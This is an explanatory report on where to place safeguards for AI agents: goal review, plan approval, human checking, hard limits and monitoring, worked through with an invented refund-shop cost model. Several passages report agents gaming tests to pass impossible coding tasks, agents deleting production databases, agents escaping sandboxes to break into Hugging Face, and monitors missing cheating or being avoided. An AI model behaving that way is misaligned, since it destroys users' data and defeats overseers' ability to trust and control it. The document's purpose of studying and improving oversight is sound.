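The best place to stop failures may not be where they start. A company might find that most of its accidents begin with badly set tasks, but still prevent more damage by restricting what its agents can access than by setting tasks better.

A hard limit is usually the best place to start when it can detect the harm, because it works whether the fault began in the goal, the plan or the execution. Reviewing goals matters more when harmful work looks like normal work. The evidence is weakest for asking a person to approve every step.

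The burst pipe shows why the two questions differ. The heating could have failed because of a fault in the goal (a setting of 2 instead of 12), the plan (a sensor behind the fridge) or the execution (a dead relay). In all three cases, a frost thermostat with its own wire to the boiler would have kept the pipe from bursting. But if somebody had typed 22 instead of 12, the family would have paid for a week of wasted gas, and the frost thermostat could not have prevented that because it responds only to cold.

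### A model with invented numbers

A simple model adds up the losses from each run-time stage:

expected loss = sum over stages of (faults per year × share that checks miss × average harm)

The average harm depends mostly on how fast harm builds up and how long it continues.

Suppose an online shop lets AI agents issue refunds. It has 100 faults a year, and 60 of them start in the goal, usually because somebody wrote a bad refund policy.

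| Stage | Faults per year | Share missed | Average harm | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal specification | 60 | 50% | $20,000 | $600,000 |
| Planning | 30 | 40% | $20,000 | $240,000 |
| Execution | 10 | 40% | $40,000 | $160,000 |
| Total | 100 | | | $1,000,000 |

The shop can make only one improvement. It could review refund policies more carefully, so that it misses 20% of goal faults instead of 50%. Or it could cap the total that agents may refund in an hour. The cap stops a run of bad refunds partway and halves the average harm at every stage, but it doesn't prevent any faults.

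| Measure | Goal | Planning | Execution | Total loss | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better goal review | $240,000 | $240,000 | $160,000 | $640,000 | $360,000 |
| Cap that recognises all the harm | $300,000 | $120,000 | $80,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Cap that misses harm from bad goals | $600,000 | $120,000 | $80,000 | $800,000 | $200,000 |

The cap saves more than goal review, even though most faults start in the goal.

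The last row changes one assumption, so that the bad policies send ordinary amounts of money to the wrong customers. Total refunds look normal, the agents never reach the cap, and the cap does nothing about goal faults. It now saves only $200,000, which makes goal review the better choice. With these numbers, the cap has to work on 53% of the harm from bad goals to match goal review.

Costs can also change which option is better. If the original cap blocked 2,000 legitimate refunds a year, at $100 each in staff time and lost business, its net saving would fall to $300,000. Goal review would then be better if it cost less than $60,000.

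Together, goal review and a cap that counts all the harm would save $680,000, less than the $860,000 sum of their separate savings, because each leaves less harm for the other to prevent.

Real organisations seldom know these numbers, and average harm is probably the hardest to estimate. A $10 million accident that happens once in 20 years adds $500,000 a year to the expected loss. But a company has an 86% chance of going three years without one, so if it relies on its own records, it may greatly underestimate the risk.

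### Reviewing goals

Correcting a goal removes a fault before any later check has to catch it. It is also the main remedy when a system causes harm by working as designed, as the selling program in the Flash Crash may have done.

The best evidence on AI agents comes from impossible tasks. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests in coding tasks so that they contradicted the written instructions. Agents were told to follow the instructions, so they could pass only by cheating. On the harder of two sets of tasks, GPT-5 cheated in 54% of cases and OpenAI's o3 in 49%. Those rates fell to 9% and 12% when agents could stop and ask for a person. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller.

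The wording of the task also affected cheating, but less reliably. On the easier set, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under a strict one with instructions to stop and explain any flawed test. On the harder set, a similar change lowered its rate only from 66% to 54%.

To test an alternative to cheating, Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, gave each of eight newer models nine coding problems with faulty automatic checkers, which might reject a correct answer. Some runs included a tool for reporting the fault to an independent authority, a written policy against cheating, or both.

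| What the agent had | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 23.6% |
| One line in the prompt against cheating | 16.9% |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% |
| Written policy | 9.7% |
| Written policy and reporting tool | 5.3% |

With the combination, agents solved about as many problems as before (52.5% compared with 50.6%), and the runs were no more expensive. Adding the reports to monitoring also raised by about ten percentage points the share of runs in which somebody would have learned that the task was broken.

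The effect may differ in size on other work, because nine problems is a small sample and cheating on them ranged from 2.5% to 77.5% before any remedy. Gomez also left out six models that already seldom cheated. All the cheating that remained under the combined measure came from two Gemini models.

An agent can report a broken task only if it notices the task is broken. It can follow an overly generous refund policy without difficulty, so a reporting tool probably wouldn't help the shop.

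The main objection to relying on goal review is that reviewers, too, can look only for mistakes they can imagine. Google's staff followed their procedures when they set up UniSuper's private cloud, but nobody knew that a blank parameter would delete it after a year.

Reviewing goals also takes a lot of work. Anthropic builds training environments, each with tasks and a rule for rewarding the model. By spring 2026 it was producing them faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes for about a month, and it found problems in more than 10% of the environments it was using, including broken tasks and rewards that a model could earn by cheating. Its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct automatic warnings as false alarms, which left faulty environments in use longer.

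### Approving plans before action

Most accidents with AI agents in ordinary use probably started in planning, so checking the plan seems natural. A person can read a short plan before anything irreversible happens. Grigorev would very likely have kept the course platform if he had read Terraform's list of planned deletions.

People seem to take plans more seriously than single commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the plans its coding agent proposes but only 3% of its requests to run a particular command. Many of those rejections may reflect taste rather than danger, so the 39% figure shows that people read plans but doesn't establish that they catch harmful ones.

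*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people using an agent for simulated everyday tasks such as booking flights and paying credit card bills. People who took part in planning and execution could repair poor plans and correct errors, which improved the results. But plausible plans misled them into trusting the agent when it was wrong. Taking part was mentally demanding, made people less confident in their decisions, and in some tasks made the plan worse. Current agents are much stronger than the ones in this study, so their plans probably need fewer repairs, but their wrong plans may look even more plausible.

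A more serious problem is that the harmful step may not be in the plan. The owner of PocketOS could have approved a sensible plan and still lost the database, because the agent decided partway through its task to delete it. Plan approval would prevent this only if the agent stopped and asked again whenever it changed its plan, which would bring back approval of individual steps.

### How well do people check?

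In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explains why supervising a machine is so difficult. She cites vigilance experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making them keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

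Automation also takes away the practice that operators need. An operator who has only watched a process for months loses the skill to control it by hand, yet has to take over when something unusual goes wrong. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automatic systems may need the most spending on training, since their operators rarely have to act.

The hardest problem she raises is that companies install an automatic system because it decides faster than a person or takes more into account, and then ask a person to confirm that it decided correctly. The person can judge only whether the result looks acceptable.

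Later research has measured how readily people accept plausible results. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a computer's recommendation despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. On those 12, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Real products may be wrong less often than these simulated suggestions, so the experiment doesn't show how often clinics make such mistakes.

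Programmers have a similar problem with coding agents. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a hidden defect. The defective code passed the automatic checks, but the instructions had warned participants that passing code could still be wrong. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

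This warning may be hard to follow. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that some developers treat test results as a guarantee that an agent's code is correct, because reviewing the code is difficult.

A visible failure made participants more careful, but perhaps not for long. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks that came right after one where the checks had failed, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The groups were small and worked on partly different tasks, so the exact difference is uncertain. Time spent on a task was a better sign of real checking than confidence. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it.

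Frequent permission requests make human review less reliable. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying attention. To measure it, the company had 1,053 paid testers work with its coding agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Testers rejected the command 13.6% of the time overall, but the rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

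Anthropic showed the same commands to a classifier, a model that judges whether an action is dangerous, and it blocked 89% of them. People caught only 6 commands that the classifier missed, so using both would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects. Developers may be more careful with a database they depend on. But a quarter of interactive sessions start with all permission requests switched off, which suggests that many developers aren't.

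Step-by-step approval can also take a lot of reviewer time. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and a person spends ten seconds on each request. At a catch rate of 13.6%, that person would spend about 20 hours reviewing requests for each dangerous command stopped. It makes more sense to ask for approval rarely, when the stakes are high, and to give the reviewer enough time and a list of exactly what will change.

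### Limiting actions

A hard limit works even when nobody is watching, and its designers don't have to predict which fault will occur. If Knight had connected its $2 million limit to its trading system, the limit would have worked against the old code, a wrong order or a badly designed strategy. In Wang and colleagues' reconstruction of the Replit accident, replacing the shared database with a temporary one ended the losses, regardless of what the agents decided.

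Zhong and colleagues tested two limits on agents facing impossible tasks. When they hid the tests from the agents, successful cheating fell almost to zero, but the agents also did worse on ordinary tasks. When they let agents read the tests but not edit them, performance recovered and agents could no longer cheat by changing the tests. This worked well for Claude Opus 4.1, which had mostly cheated that way, but it did not stop models from writing code that recognised a particular test and returned the expected answer.

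Limits also differ in how much upkeep they need and how much useful work they hold up. Permissions and sandboxes keep an agent away from things it might damage, but someone has to reconfigure them whenever the work changes. Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance". Caps are easier to maintain if normal activity stays well below them. Staged release delays useful updates along with harmful ones. Making an action reversible blocks the least work, because the action goes ahead and the owner can still undo it, as with Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions. But such a delay can't take back leaked data or undo a trade with another firm.

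The classifier in Anthropic's coding tool judges each action and can be wrong, so it is not a hard limit in this sense. It still missed 7% of a set of deliberately difficult attacks after Apollo Research, a company that tests AI safety, helped strengthen it.

Critics of relying on limits argue that capable agents will eventually find a gap. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent incidents like the attack on Hugging Face. In that case, OpenAI had tested and approved the sandbox, but its agents escaped by combining several unknown flaws in a connected service. In the three incidents that Anthropic reported in July, by contrast, a misconfiguration had left the internet connection open, so an ordinary working barrier might well have prevented them.

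If failures shift towards the goal as automation becomes more capable, limits could become less useful, because more of the harm would look like normal work and agents would be better at getting past the limits. Limits that take little effort are still worth including today, but not all oversight effort should go into them.

### Detecting and stopping

Monitoring can catch faults that nobody foresaw clearly enough to write a rule against, but it works only if a person or an automated system can act before most of the harm is done.

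OpenAI had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but it was not running them on the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) says that the company's current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. The company's actual alarm came on 19 July, about a week after the break-in. However, that result comes from testing the monitors on a past incident that OpenAI's investigators already understood. An alert is also useful only if people recognise what it means. An OpenAI team had seen an agent using a message board as early as late May, and the tests still went ahead in July.

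Monitoring also seems to get harder as the work becomes more complex. In *ImpossibleBench*, AI monitors detected 86% to 89% of cheating on the simpler coding tasks but only 42% to 65% on tasks that involved many files.

For severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That would have been fast enough for an attack that developed over several days. But Knight, at its average pace, would have made about $4.5 billion of unwanted trades in 30 minutes, and PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds.

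Bainbridge offers a sensible rule for choosing between people and automatic shutdown. If stopping is simple and causes little loss, the system should stop by itself. If a failure takes several minutes to develop, a person may have time to work out what is happening. If it takes seconds, the response has to be automatic. If nobody can build a reliable automatic response and a failure would be unacceptable, nobody should build the process. Stopping an AI agent in a test is usually simple and causes little loss, but stopping a payment system or a cloud region can itself cause an outage.

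### What regulators and laboratories have chosen

American regulators gave priority to limits on orders. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) set out the Market Access Rule, under which Knight later paid its penalty. The rule ended some brokers' practice of letting customers send unchecked orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name. Before orders reach the market, brokers must block any that exceed a preset credit or capital threshold or appear to be mistaken. They must also review their controls every year, and the chief executive must certify them.

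To show why checks after the trade were not enough, the SEC imagined a faulty algorithm sending 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If staff took two minutes to notice, the algorithm would have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

Brokers had to comply with the rule from July 2011, but Knight's systems still did not enforce its limit when its software ran out of control in August 2012. *Market Access*, from FINRA, the body that supervises American brokers, lists firms that had no order limits or capital thresholds on some trading systems, especially for bonds. The rule also covers only securities, so it would not have applied to the futures sale in the official account of the Flash Crash.

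The *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) by the FCA, Britain's regulator, covered the whole process of building and running trading algorithms at ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate checks on orders before they reached the market. The firms introduced new algorithms slowly, often starting with small trial trades that staff watched closely.

The weaknesses were mostly in preparation and understanding. Some firms tested their algorithms against too few market conditions or had no written procedure for testing. Some compliance staff knew too little about the algorithms to question how they traded. The FCA asked two of the ten firms for attestations, or formal statements, to make sure they made progress, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

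After the break-ins of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced several measures in August. Both strengthened their sandboxes and increased monitoring. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold and expanded the grading rules that reward a model for identifying a broken task or stopping safely.

Anthropic built a classifier that blocks attempts to escape from a test, ends the task and alerts a person. The company asks outside testers to confirm that each task has a solution and to state which targets and actions are allowed. They should also write boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"), because an instruction still applies if somebody leaves the connection open by mistake.

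| Measures | Goals and scope | Limits on actions | Detecting and stopping | Published evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market Access Rule | Not its subject | Order and capital thresholds | Immediate trade reports to surveillance staff | The SEC's forecast |
| Practices in the UK review | Written purpose for each algorithm at many firms | Checks before orders, small trial trades | Surveillance for market abuse | Compliance at ten firms |
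| OpenAI, August 2026 | Rewards for stopping safely | Isolated sandboxes and networks | Required monitoring, 30-minute rule | Tests on past records and in simulations |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Solvable tasks, explicit scope | Stronger sandboxes | Classifier that blocks and ends the task | Simulations |

Neither AI company's list relies on a person approving each plan before an agent acts, which fits the research on human approval.

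None of these documents shows that the measures reduced incidents. The SEC was predicting the effect of a new rule, and the FCA checked whether firms complied with existing ones. OpenAI and Anthropic gave no incident counts from before and after their changes. Anthropic says only that it suspects its earlier work on training environments prevented worse incidents. The experiments on reporting tools, restricted access and classifiers are better evidence, but they measure cheating and dangerous commands in tests, not accidents in real use.

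Serious incidents are also too rare to show quickly whether a change has helped. A company that averages two a year has about a one in seven chance of a year with none, even if it changes nothing. Tracking blocked attempts per thousand runs would show a change sooner, although a fall could also mean that agents had learned to avoid the monitor.
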